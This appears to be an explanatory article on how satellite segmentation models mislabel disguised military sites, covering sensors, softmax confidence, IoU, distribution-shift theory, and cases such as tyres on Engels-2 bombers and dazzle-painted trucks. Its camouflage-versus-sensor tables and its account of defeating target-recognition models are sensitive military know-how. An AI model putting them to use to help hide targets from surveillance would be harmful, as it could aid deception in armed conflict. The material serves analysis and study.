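# Uncertainty in satellite image segmentation when military sites are disguised

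## What does a segmentation model do with a satellite image of a military site?

A semantic segmentation model gives every pixel of an image a class label, such as runway, building or vegetation. The output is a label map, or mask, which people and programs can measure in ways they cannot measure a photograph. These models are trained on images that people have labelled, which mostly show ordinary civil land. Armed forces disguise airfields, depots and missile sites with nets, paint and dummies. A model may then label a netted hangar as woodland, with as high a confidence score as it would give real woodland. Whether the output could indicate uncertainty instead depends on what the sensor recorded and how the model turns the image into a mask.

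### What the sensor records

Ground sample distance (GSD) is the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller GSD means more detail. NASA's *Resolution* gives a GSD of 1 km for most bands of MODIS, an instrument that monitors whole continents, and shows an image from the Landsat 8 satellite at 30 m. Commercial imagery is much more detailed. L3Harris, a US defence company, lists optical images at 0.3 m in panchromatic (a single black-and-white channel) and 1.2 m in colour.

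An invented example gives a sense of scale. Take a tile of 200 by 200 pixels at 0.5 m, i.e., 100 m by 100 m of ground, with one aircraft hangar on it. The hangar measures 30 m by 20 m and fills 2,400 of the 40,000 pixels, or 6% of the tile. At other distances the same 600 square metres come to very different pixel counts:

| Imagery | Metres per pixel | Pixels on the invented hangar |
|---|---|---|
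| Commercial optical, panchromatic | 0.3 | about 6,700 |
| The invented tile | 0.5 | 2,400 |
| Commercial optical, colour | 1.2 | about 420 |
| Commercial thermal | 3.5 | about 50 |
| Sentinel-2 optical (European, free) | 10 | 6 |
| Landsat optical | 30 | less than 1 |

Much of the research on uncertainty in Earth-observation segmentation falls near the bottom of this table. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses crop and forest maps at 10 m resolution, which is too coarse to show a hangar clearly. Applying its findings to single buildings therefore requires caution.

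A spectral band is a range of wavelengths that the sensor records separately. Ordinary colour images have three bands. NASA calls an instrument with three to ten bands multispectral and one with hundreds hyperspectral. The extra bands help because two materials of the same visible colour can reflect other wavelengths differently. Living leaves, for example, reflect near-infrared light strongly, while ordinary green paint generally does not. NASA's *What is Remote Sensing?* compares a material's pattern of reflection across the spectrum to a fingerprint.

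Optical sensors depend on sunlight and a clear sky. Thermal sensors record emitted heat, so they also work at night, although dense cloud still blocks them. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, specifies a resolution of up to 3.5 m per pixel, compared with roughly 100 m for Landsat's thermal images. The company claims in *High resolution thermal data from space* that such images can indicate activity inside structures. Its HotSat-2 satellite began commercial operations in June 2026, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

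A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out pulses at wavelengths of centimetres to a metre, which pass through cloud, and records the energy that returns. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* explains that buildings produce a "double bounce" (off the ground and then the wall, or the reverse), and that radar images have a grainy pattern, called speckle, because each resolution cell mixes the echoes of many small reflectors. What the pulse reaches depends on its wavelength. At about 3 cm it mostly stops at the top leaves of a broadleaf forest, while at about 23 cm it reaches large branches and trunks. Radar images are also becoming more detailed. *Iceye's Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution* (Jewett, 2026) reports that the operator Iceye has announced a satellite designed for resolution as fine as 11 cm.

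### Labels for images, boxes and pixels

Segmentation is easy to confuse with classification and detection. Classification gives the whole image one label, which might be "airfield" for the invented tile. Detection draws a box around each object and gives the box a label and a score. Segmentation labels each of the tile's 40,000 pixels, which also gives the outline of the hangar. Results from one task do not automatically transfer to another, partly because a classifier can correctly label the tile "airfield" while a segmentation model misses the hangar.

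The simplest segmentation problem has two classes. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation of Aerial Images Using an Embedded U-Net* (2025) uses a public dataset of 180 images, each 5,000 pixels square, in which every pixel is either "building" or "not building". The program therefore has to classify 25 million pixels per image. Since the network takes in only a small area at a time, the program segments the image in pieces and merges the results into one map.

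### From image to mask

*BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset for Europe, describes most current Earth-observation systems as encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and the decoder turns those lists into class scores for each pixel.

Clay v1.5, an open encoder with 311 million parameters, is an example of the first half. *Clay v1.5* (Sánchez-Andrade Nuño, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes how it cuts an image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. At 0.5 m a patch covers 4 m by 4 m, so the invented tile yields 625 patches and the hangar covers the area of about 38. The network converts each patch into 1,024 numbers, weighting the pixel values according to the wavelength of each band, and adds information on position, GSD, date and location. The patches then pass through 24 processing layers, which adjust the numbers for each patch based on all the others,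 so a grey rectangle beside a taxiway can get different numbers from one in a car park.

Such a list of numbers is an embedding. Clay produces one for every patch and another for the whole image. In a test by Sánchez-Andrade Nuño and colleagues, the patch embeddings gave the correct quarter of the image for a location 99% of the time, against 42% for the whole-image embedding and 25% for guessing. Averaging the patch embeddings doesn't solve the problem. In a search for solar farms, the average diluted compact arrays into the surrounding scrubland. The same could plausibly happen to a hangar covering 6% of a tile, so a warning system built on one embedding per image may have little information about the hangar.

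The decoder combines the patch embeddings, restores the original pixel grid and gives each pixel one score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For a pixel with scores s_1 to s_K over K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K)).

Suppose a pixel on the hangar roof has a score of 3 for building, 1 for vegetation and 0 for bare ground. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The program writes "building" into the mask because that class has the highest probability, 0.84, which is the model's confidence for the pixel.

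The probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. Scores of −7, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities as scores of 3, 1 and 0, so a pixel that matches every class poorly can have the same confidence as one that matches "building" well. The probabilities of the listed classes must also add up to one, which leaves none for "something else".

A conventional segmentation model assigns every pixel to a class on a fixed list, even if the pixel shows a disguise material that the list doesn't include. *HyperImageNet* (2026), a benchmark of hyperspectral images, includes a 32nd type of land cover that is absent from the 31 known classes, and conventional networks inevitably assign its pixels to one of the 31. Adding a catch-all class does not solve this problem. The six-class masks in *Enhancing Ground-to-Aerial Image Matching for Visual Misinformation Detection Using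 Semantic Segmentation* (2025) include "clutter" alongside buildings, roads, cars and two kinds of vegetation, but a model learns clutter from examples like any other class, and striped netting may resemble none of those examples.

Newer open-vocabulary models take their class names as text at the time of use. They compare the embedding of each image region with the embedding of each name, so an operator can add "camouflage net" without retraining the model. In the standard formulation, described in *Perturbation-Regularized Open-Vocabulary Remote Sensing Segmentation with Unified Multi-Domain Evaluation* (2026), every pixel still receives one of the supplied names, so the operator has to think of the right name first. Some systems can instead mark land cover as unknown, including HyperFree, a fine-tuned model reported in *HyperImageNet*.

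### Scoring the hangar

When the hangar in the invented tile is in plain view, the model labels 2,200 of the hangar's 2,400 pixels correctly and wrongly adds 200 pixels of apron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels that the predicted and true areas share, divided by the number that lie in either. Here that is 2,200 / 2,600, or 0.85. After the owner covers the hangar with netting, the model finds 600 of the hangar's pixels and adds 100 false ones, so IoU falls to 600 / 2,500, or 0.24.

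Two further measures separate the kinds of error. Precision is the share of predicted hangar pixels that are hangar, and recall is the share of true hangar pixels that the model finds.

| Invented example | In plain view | Under netting |
|---|---|---|
| Hangar pixels found, of 2,400 | 2,200 | 600 |
| False hangar pixels | 200 | 100 |
| IoU | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.92 | 0.25 |
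| Share of all pixels correct, hangar against the rest | 99% | 95% |

Precision barely changes because most of the pixels the model still labels as hangar are hangar. The errors are mainly in the 1,800 hangar pixels that now carry another label. As the last row shows, headline figures can mislead, since a model can mislabel three quarters of a building and still label about 95% of the tile correctly. Researchers therefore usually report mean IoU (mIoU), the average IoU over classes, although a poor score on one class can have little effect on that average when there are many classes.

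### A pretrained encoder with a small decoder

Labelling pixels by hand is slow, and few organisations can do it for millions of images, so the common approach is to train a large encoder once on unlabelled imagery and reuse it. Clay, for example, learned from 72.1 million image tiles by using the visible patches in each tile to reconstruct the 75% that were hidden. A user then keeps the encoder's parameters fixed ("frozen") and trains only a decoder on a modest labelled set. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this shared encoder with light task-specific heads the dominant way of deploying such models. The decoder can be very small; the simplest one in *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) has about 46,000 parameters.

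Pretraining the encoder added very little accuracy in a test on flood maps with plentiful labels. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño and colleagues compared four set-ups at 10 m resolution, scoring the IoU of the water class out of 100. A single linear layer on the frozen pretrained encoder reached 74.8, because patches 80 m wide blurred the shorelines. Using a decoder with 8.9 million parameters instead raised the score to 83.3. Retraining the whole network gave 83.8, a difference that could be chance. A conventional network of 31 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 83.1. Pretraining helps mainly when labels are few, which is presumably the case for anyone mapping military sites.

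Training on satellite images does not guarantee a better encoder either. Lehmann and colleagues could not distinguish encoders trained on Earth-observation data from those trained on everyday photographs by their accuracy on four classification datasets of undisturbed images. *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing* (2026) compared each of five satellite-trained encoders with a generic counterpart. Two of the five were trained on the same satellite images by the same general method, reconstructing hidden patches, but one did better than its counterpart and the other did worse.

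A change of sensor is a stricter limit. Sánchez-Andrade Nuño and colleagues trained a classifier on Clay's embeddings of Sentinel-2 images. Its score fell by 41 to 57 points out of 100 when they applied it to embeddings of the same places from radar, Landsat or aerial cameras. Clay's encoder can process images from all these sensors, but each sensor needs its own trained head, or at least a correction.

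If a frozen encoder gives a hangar under camouflage netting the same embeddings as a stand of trees, no decoder that relies on those embeddings can tell the two apart, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

### What marks a base from above

Image analysts have long recorded which features become visible at each level of detail. The Federation of American Scientists' *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* reproduces the American scale, which runs from 0 to 9 and has parallel lists for different kinds of imagery. The scale uses ground resolved distance, the size of the finest detail an image resolves, which differs from GSD and is usually larger. When this distance is more than 9 m, an analyst can tell runways from taxiways at a large airfield. At 4.5 to 9 m, an analyst can see large hangars and can identify a site for the SA-5, a Soviet air-defence missile, from its road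 pattern and general layout. At 2.5 to 4.5 m, mounds, concrete aprons, security fences and revetments (walls or banks that shield vehicles and aircraft from blast) become visible. At 1.2 to 2.5 m, an analyst can also see freshly built weapon positions, with their berms and scarred ground.

*NATO Target Reporting Categories*, from NCAP, a British archive of aerial photography, summarises a NATO standard that gives analysts 45 minutes to report after a reconnaissance aircraft lands. A report on an airfield must cover the runways' surface, dimensions and orientation, the hardening and camouflage of aircraft shelters, the stores of fuel and weapons, and any air defences. A report on a camp includes building types and access to road and rail.

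Few of these cues correspond to a single class in a mask. A hangar and a warehouse are both labeled "building", and the six-class list above doesn't include berms. The evidence for a base is largely in how objects are arranged, such as shelters spaced along a taxiway or a loop of road around mounds, so a person or a second program has to look for patterns in the mask. A few wrong pixels may not hide these patterns, but a missing taxiway could.

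A mask also gives the hangar's area, which is the number of hangar pixels times 0.25 square metres. In the invented example, the plain-view mask gives the true area of 600 square metres because its 200 missed pixels and 200 false ones cancel out, while the netted mask gives 175. Satellites and drones that cannot transmit every image can segment images on board, and investigators can compare masks to match a ground photograph to a place.

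*OVERSEEC* (Rana, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Texas at Austin and the US Army Research Laboratory, uses masks to plan off-road routes for driverless vehicles. It assigns each type of terrain a penalty and searches for a route with a low total. Pixels that don't score high enough for any class get the highest penalty, which is a sensible precaution against unfamiliar ground but doesn't protect against confident mistakes. If the model confidently labeled a building under netting as trees, the planner would give it the same penalty as trees.

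## How do armed forces change what a site looks like from above?

Netting is one of several ways to change what a sensor records. The Federation of American Scientists (2011) found five related techniques in the U.S. Army field manual *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010): hiding, blending, disguising, disrupting and decoying. Hiding puts a screen between the target and the sensor. Blending makes the target look like its background, while disguising makes it look like something else. Disrupting breaks up the regular shapes that people use to recognise the target, and decoying gives the enemy a false target.

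Hiding a hangar and blending it into its surroundings have much the same effect on a segmentation model, since either way the hangar's pixels end up looking like trees or bare ground. It matters more whether the result looks ordinary. A disguised site may resemble a common scene of another class, such as woodland, or it may look unlike anything in the training images, as when a ground crew covers a bomber in tyres. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on.

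Few measures work equally well against every sensor. The table describes ordinary versions, and purpose-made materials can do better.

| Measure | Optical image | Thermal image | Radar image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net or foliage over a building | Hides colour and outline; shadow and tracks may remain | A warm building can warm the net | Plain dry cloth lets much of the pulse through |
| Imitation of a harmless scene | Replaces the roof with streets or fields | Heat may not fit the imitated scene | Walls still return an echo |
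| Silhouette painted on the ground | Right outline, no shadow | No engine heat | No raised surfaces to return an echo |
| Inflatable dummy | Right outline and a shadow | No engine heat unless it contains a heater | Weak echo unless it carries reflectors |
| Disruptive paint | Breaks up the shape but is conspicuous | Usually a smaller change | Almost no change |

### Nets and foliage

A net in leaf colours works best against a camera that records only visible light. A cover that matches the trees in a colour photograph can still stand out in a multispectral image if it does not reflect near-infrared light as they do. Cut branches match the trees in the near-infrared band at first but not as they dry, so a site that initially blends in may become visible later. The Army manual recommends conifers over broadleaved trees because conifers keep their chlorophyll response longer after cutting.

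Shadow is harder to remove. An object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(e) on flat ground, where e is the sun's angle above the horizon. Suppose the invented hangar from the previous section is 10 m tall and the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, directly facing its long side. The shadow is about 17 m long and covers roughly 2,100 pixels at 0.5 m, almost as many as the roof's 2,400. A net laid directly on the building changes the roof's colour but leaves most of that shadow in place.

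A net over each launcher doesn't hide the tracks and roads around it, so the road pattern of an SA-5 missile site can still identify it. Heat can also reveal equipment, because a running generator warms whatever covers it. Several countries have been replacing older camouflage with multispectral systems, which combine protection in visible light, infrared and radar.

Older images can also expose a net. If an archive shows a hangar in March and a small wood in the same place in April, a person comparing the two images will be suspicious. A model that labels each image separately can't make that comparison.

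### A bomber factory disguised as a suburb

Imitation can disguise a whole installation, as it did at Boeing's Plant 2 in Seattle. The plant covered nearly 25 acres (about 10 hectares) and built more than 360 B-17 bombers a month at its wartime peak. In 1942, the US Army called up John Detlie, a Hollywood art director, to hide it from the air (Cascade PBS, 2024). His team built a residential neighbourhood on the roof, with burlap streets, 53 squat houses, and trees made of chicken wire and painted feathers.

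Most of the imitation houses were smaller than real ones, and the cars looked flattened. This worked because a photograph taken from thousands of feet up shows very little height, but the shading had to be right. With the sun at 30 degrees, a real house 6 m tall casts a shadow about 10 m long, and an imitation 2 m tall casts one of about 3.5 m. Painted shading can make up the difference, but only for one position of the sun.

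The builders also continued the false roads across the neighbouring airfield and up a wooded hillside, so the suburb did not stop abruptly at the edge of the roof. This continuity might help mislead a modern network, which also uses each patch's surroundings.

The Army dismantled the suburb in 1946. No enemy bombers ever came, so nobody knows whether it would have deceived their crews. It would probably do worse against a full set of modern sensors. About 30,000 people worked at the plant in shifts around the clock, and the heat and traffic of such a factory would not fit a quiet street of 53 houses.

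### Dummies and painted silhouettes

When a segmentation model labels a dummy aircraft as real, it adds false aircraft pixels to the mask, which lowers precision. A net that hides a hangar lowers recall instead, because the hangar's pixels are missing from the mask.

Russian forces have painted outlines of Tu-95 bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), an article on the defence news site The War Zone, reproduces satellite images of the outlines beside a real Tu-95. A submarine outline also appeared at a Russian naval base, with a false sail (the tower on a submarine's back). The War Zone infers from the images that the likely purpose was to draw missiles away from real targets.

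A flat outline can have the right shape, size and location in a single optical image, but it casts no shadow, and two images taken from different angles would show that it has no height. The raised sail on the false submarine would at least cast a shadow.

A convincing dummy has to reproduce more than an outline. General David Allvin, then Chief of Staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would not be enough, because an adversary's algorithms would discount it immediately. He asked how a decoy could mimic a "signature" and a "pattern of life", meaning the routine activity around a real aircraft. A dummy may look real in one image but be exposed by a month of images in which no fuel truck visits it. The problem of fooling several sensors at once is old. Leland and Hanshaw were already compiling data on full-scale visual and multispectral decoys for the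 US Army in 1980.

### Tyres on the bombers at Engels-2

In late August 2023, satellite images showed strange coverings on bombers at Engels-2, but the first images were too coarse to identify them. Sharper images showed tyres on at least five Tu-95MS and three Tu-160 aircraft, according to The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*. The tyres lay along the tops of the fuselages and, on some of the Tu-95s, further out along the wings. A car tyre is roughly 0.65 m across, so even at 0.3 m per pixel it spans only about two pixels.

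The images show the tyres but not their purpose. The War Zone argued that they were meant to confuse missiles. Ukraine had just begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile, which a Ukrainian official said has an infrared seeker that compares the view ahead with a stored image. Tyres could break up the aircraft's infrared outline and disrupt the match. No tyres had been seen during earlier attacks by cruder drones, which suggested a link to the new missile. The War Zone acknowledged that the tyres might have another purpose and that their effectiveness was unknown. Other observers suggested that they gave some physical protection against drones.

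Schuyler Moore was chief technology officer of US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. At an event on 13 September 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she gave the example of looking for a plane in a picture taken from above. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

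The War Zone overstated Moore's remark by reporting it as confirmation of its theory. In that passage she did not mention Russia or Engels-2, or say what anyone had intended. Her example was software that finds aircraft in overhead images, while the original theory was about the seeker on an approaching missile. She also gave no error rate and did not name a model. The remark is reasonable evidence that US Central Command regards tyres as a known weakness of computer vision, but the explanation for the tyres at Engels-2 is still an American interpretation of a Russian practice.

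Moore was mainly concerned with how quickly models can adapt. She said developers update them perhaps twice a year, while an enemy starts covering things in tarpaulins or using different vehicles. If it takes six months to retrain a model to handle tyres on wings, the enemy can put something else there the next day. Her command was therefore testing tools that let users label new images and retrain a model themselves.

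### The striped trucks of 2026

From late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with bold white patterns spread on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ trucks in two designs, zebra-like stripes and swirling leaf shapes, both of which extended over the wheels. The term "dazzle" comes from the paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917, which made it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's range and course.

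Drones see these trucks from nearby, so the trucks are only an indirect guide to installations seen by satellite. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* said that Hornets, the US-made attack drones that Ukraine uses, mostly fly along the roads at around 200 m. In a satellite image with 0.3 m pixels, a truck 2.5 m wide spans about eight pixels, and any stripe narrower than a pixel would blur into its neighbours.

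The evidence of motive is better for the paint than for the tyres, because some of it comes from the Russian side. Pro-Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to deceive the automatic tracking systems of enemy drones, according to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished in Modern Ghana. The bloggers do not speak for the Russian defence ministry, but James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, also thought this was "almost certainly" the rationale.

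Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the classifier's training images. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his Radionavigation Laboratory, repeats the point. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Military Academy told RFE/RL that developers can't simply make the models more flexible, because a model trained to find military buses should not generalise to school buses.

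It is unclear whether the stripes work. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that his side would hit the trucks however the Russians painted them, but he has an obvious interest in saying so. A successful strike also doesn't show that the software recognised the truck. Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, and a person can recognise a striped truck at once.

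Experts also differ on thermal cameras. According to UNITED24 Media, the Ukrainian publication Defense Express said the pattern would not affect them. Newdick wrote only that infrared sensors might be unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, so stripes could produce some thermal contrast on a sunny day. According to a comment to France 24 published by RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, whether the pattern affects thermal cameras depends on how drones combine their cameras and on whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature.

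Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly. Developers would need thousands of images of painted vehicles to retrain a classifier, after which the owner could change the paint. Newdick pointed out that a developer could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck. An odd-looking disguise can keep a model from recognizing a vehicle and still make the vehicle easy to notice.

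### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war allows most of these methods. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage and decoys among the permitted ruses of war, which covers nets, tyres, stripes and dummy aircraft.

Article 37(1) of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, or entitles the deceiver to protection, with the intention of betraying that trust. Pretending to be a civilian in order to attack is an example. According to the Case Matrix Network, a legal information service, the statute of the International Criminal Court is narrower because it criminalizes treacherous killing and wounding but not treacherous capture. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that the ban on perfidy also applies in internal armed conflicts.

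A separate article of the Protocol prohibits improper use of the red cross and similar emblems, so an army may not paint a red cross on the roof of an ammunition store even if nobody is killed as a result. Disguising a military site as ordinary civilian property is a harder case. Imitation houses on a factory roof hide a target, but nobody uses them to kill or capture anyone, so they appear to fall outside Article 37(1). Launching missiles from beneath the same houses would come much closer to perfidy.

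### Disguised sites and forged images

All these measures change the scene before the satellite records it. A forger instead changes the image file afterwards, for example by erasing a hangar or pasting in an aircraft. Physical disguise and forgery can produce identical pixels, but different checks expose them. Comparing a forged file with the satellite operator's original reveals the change, as does comparing it with another company's image of the same place, which will still show the erased hangar.

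Checking that the file is authentic does not expose a camouflage net, and neither does comparing it with an image taken an hour later by a second optical satellite, which records the same net. A different kind of sensor, an older image or a closer look at shadows and tracks may help. The distinction between altering a file and altering the site also applies to patterns computed to make a model err. A forger can adjust individual pixels in a file, but a pattern on a real roof has to keep its effect despite sensor blur and changes in light, haze and viewing angle.

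## Why is disguise a distribution shift, and how does it differ from cloud or a new region?

A segmentation model learns from pairs of an image x and its correct label y. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each pair, which reflects how common each scene is and which labels go with it. A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution in use differs from the one in the training data. Covering a hangar with camouflage netting produces a pair that the training data rarely contain, an image that looks like foliage with the correct label "hangar". Disguise is therefore a distribution shift, but so are a cloudy week and a move to another continent. Which part of the joint distribution changes affects whether the model can detect the shift and whether a developer can correct for it.

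Below, x is a small image patch and y is what stands on that piece of ground. The same reasoning applies to each pixel of a mask.

### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y given x) × p(x) = p(x given y) × p(y).

Here p(x) is how common each appearance is, and p(y) is how common each class is. The model estimates p(y given x), the probability of each class for a patch with a certain appearance. The term p(x given y) is how common each appearance is within a class.

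*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the first split when the features cause the label, as in credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. It uses the second when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. The second split applies to satellite images, since the hangar on the ground causes the pixels.

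| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x) | p(y given x) | Hazy images become more common |
| Label | p(y) | p(x given y) | A model trained on countryside is used around airfields |
| Conditional | p(x given y) | p(y) | Owners put nets over their hangars |
| Concept | p(y given x) | p(x) | A mapping agency starts counting tents as buildings |
| New class | The list of classes | The known classes | A kind of site appears that has no label |

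Authors use these names inconsistently. The table's definition of conditional shift follows *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), but Moreno-Torres and colleagues call the same change concept shift when the class causes the features. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2024) calls satellite images from a new region covariate shift and images of a new class "semantic shift".

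Whether a disguise creates a new class depends on the list of labels. A hangar under a net is still a hangar, so the net causes a conditional shift for a model with a hangar class. If an analyst wants the model to label the net itself and the list has no label for nets, the net is a new class.

### What a net does to the probabilities

Bayes' rule connects the two splits:

p(hangar given x) = p(x given hangar) × p(hangar) / p(x).

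In an invented set of 100,000 patches, 2% are hangars. In the training data, 1% of hangars look like vegetation, perhaps because trees overhang them, and so do 50% of the other patches. In this example, the model has learned the resulting probabilities exactly. The owners then cover their hangars until 60% look like vegetation.

| Per 100,000 patches | Before netting | After netting |
|---|---|---|
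| Hangars | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hangars that look like vegetation | 20 | 1,200 |
| Other patches that look like vegetation | 49,000 | 49,000 |
| Share of all patches that look like vegetation | 49.0% | 50.2% |
| True chance that a vegetation-like patch is a hangar | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Chance that the model reports | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The nets changed p(x given y) but not p(y), and the true p(y given x) rose almost sixtyfold. This rules out a pure covariate shift, in which the model's learned probabilities would still be right.

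Even if a model used the correct probability of 2.4% that a vegetation-like patch is a hangar, it would still label the patch as vegetation, with slightly lower confidence, because the patch has a 97.6% chance of being something else. The uncertainty about each patch is small, even though the mask misses 60% of the hangars. To find them, an operator would have to check about 42 vegetation-like patches for each hangar.

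A dummy causes the opposite error. If an air base with 20 bombers adds 10 convincing dummies, an aircraft-shaped patch has a 67% chance of being a real bomber, but a model trained before the dummies arrived may still assign it a probability of nearly 100%.

Label shift is much easier to correct. Around airfields, hangars might make up 10% of patches instead of 2%, which raises the chance that a vegetation-like patch is a hangar from 0.04% to 0.2%. A developer who knows the new share can put it into Bayes' rule without retraining the model. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes such reweighting as a typical correction when a disease is more common in one hospital than another. Reweighting doesn't help with nets, because they don't change the share of hangars.

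Collecting new images without labels does not solve the problem either. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) calls conditional shift "in general ill-posed", because old labelled data and new unlabelled images do not determine the new p(x given y). In the invented example, a developer without labels sees only that vegetation-like patches have risen from 49.0% to 50.2% of the total. The same rise would occur if nobody had netted anything and the vegetation-like share of patches without hangars had gone from 50% to 51.2%, as it might in spring. The true chance that a vegetation-like patch is a hangar would then still be 0.04%. The paper allows an exception for changes of a simple known form, such as shifting and rescaling the values of x. A uniform change in brightness might qualify, but a net replaces the roof's appearance altogether.

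### Cloud and new regions

Cloud covers hangars and woods alike. If thick cloud hides 10% of the patches in the invented set, it hides 200 hangars among 10,000 patches, so a white patch has a 2% probability of being a hangar. If it hides 60%, it hides 1,200 hangars among 60,000 patches, and the probability is still 2%. The patches that remain visible also keep their old probabilities. Cloud that is independent of what lies beneath it changes how common each appearance is but not p(y given x), so it is a covariate shift. (Moreno-Torres and colleagues would reserve the term for problems in which the features cause the label, but the arithmetic is the same.) A net differs from cloud because its owner puts it over the hangar and not over the wood.

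Cloud can still cause errors. In a covariate shift the right answer for each image stays the same, but a model that has seen little cloud may never have learned it. Lehmann and colleagues, who tested models on simulated cloud and sensor noise, count these as covariate shift only "to the extent that the label remains recoverable". A hangar is still recognisable through thin haze. Under thick cloud, a model has only the base rate of 2% to go on, but the cloud itself is easy to see. A good camouflage net can make the label unrecoverable even in a sharp image taken on a clear day.

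Lehmann and colleagues also place shifts on a scale from near to far, with haze over a familiar scene at the near end and a new sensor or a distinctly different region at the far end. Netting is hard to place on this scale because a hangar disguised as woodland can be very close to the training images, yet the model still mislabels it.

A new region usually changes several things at once. *Ground-to-Satellite Knowledge Distillation for Crop Classification under Temporal and Geographic Shift* (2026) notes that the same crop's satellite signature varies by place and year because of differences in climate, growth stage, farming practice and imaging conditions. This changes p(x given y), as a camouflage net does. Class frequencies may change too. In a crop-mapping task in *ChronoEarth-492K* (2026), a large dataset of hyperspectral images, the training and test areas are far apart and have noticeably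 different label distributions.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote in 2012 that they considered shifts in both p(y) and p(x given y) impossible to solve. That is true of arbitrary changes, but real regions have a lot in common. The crop study added ground photographs during training, meant to direct the classifier towards plant properties that hold across regions. The classifier used only satellite data afterwards. Its score on familiar areas and years rose by up to 5.1 points out of 100, and for classifiers built on frozen embeddings the advantage was larger in other years and in a Mediterranean region left out of training. Some stable connection between crop and image evidently still held there. Disguise is different because the owner of a hangar, unlike a farmer, has a reason to remove such a connection.

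### Odd-looking and ordinary-looking disguise

Whether a patch is unfamiliar depends on how common its appearance was in the training images, i.e., on p(x) during training. It does not depend on the true label. This separates two kinds of disguise that both count as conditional shift:

- An odd-looking disguise leaves the range of the training images. Tyres on a bomber's wings and stripes on a truck are examples, and p(x) for them is close to zero.
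- An ordinary-looking disguise lands where the training images are dense. A hangar under a good foliage net looks like 49% of the patches in the invented training set.

A model can detect a disguise as unfamiliar only if the disguise looks odd. If a netted hangar and a real wood produce the same pixels, every calculation based on those pixels gives the same result for both, including any score for unfamiliarity. Todd Humphreys explained the striped trucks to RFE/RL by saying that they fall outside the training data. That explanation would not work for a net that looks just like woodland, because pictures of woodland are plentiful.

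Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider algorithms that learn from familiar data only and must then assign each new input to a known class or to one extra class for everything unfamiliar. The task is learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any available classifier could achieve as the training data grow. When some appearances can come from either familiar or unfamiliar data, no algorithm can manage this for every possible kind of unfamiliar data. For example, the best way to classify a vegetation-like patch depends on how many hangars have nets, which can't be learned from the training images. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also discusses this overlap, and describes the extra assumptions that could make detection work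 in such cases as unrealistic.

The theory is more encouraging about odd-looking disguise. Fang and colleagues find that a model can learn to detect unfamiliar images when they clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. A bomber with tyres on it may not differ that clearly, because most of its outline is unchanged. They also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar images don't overlap, and advise against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

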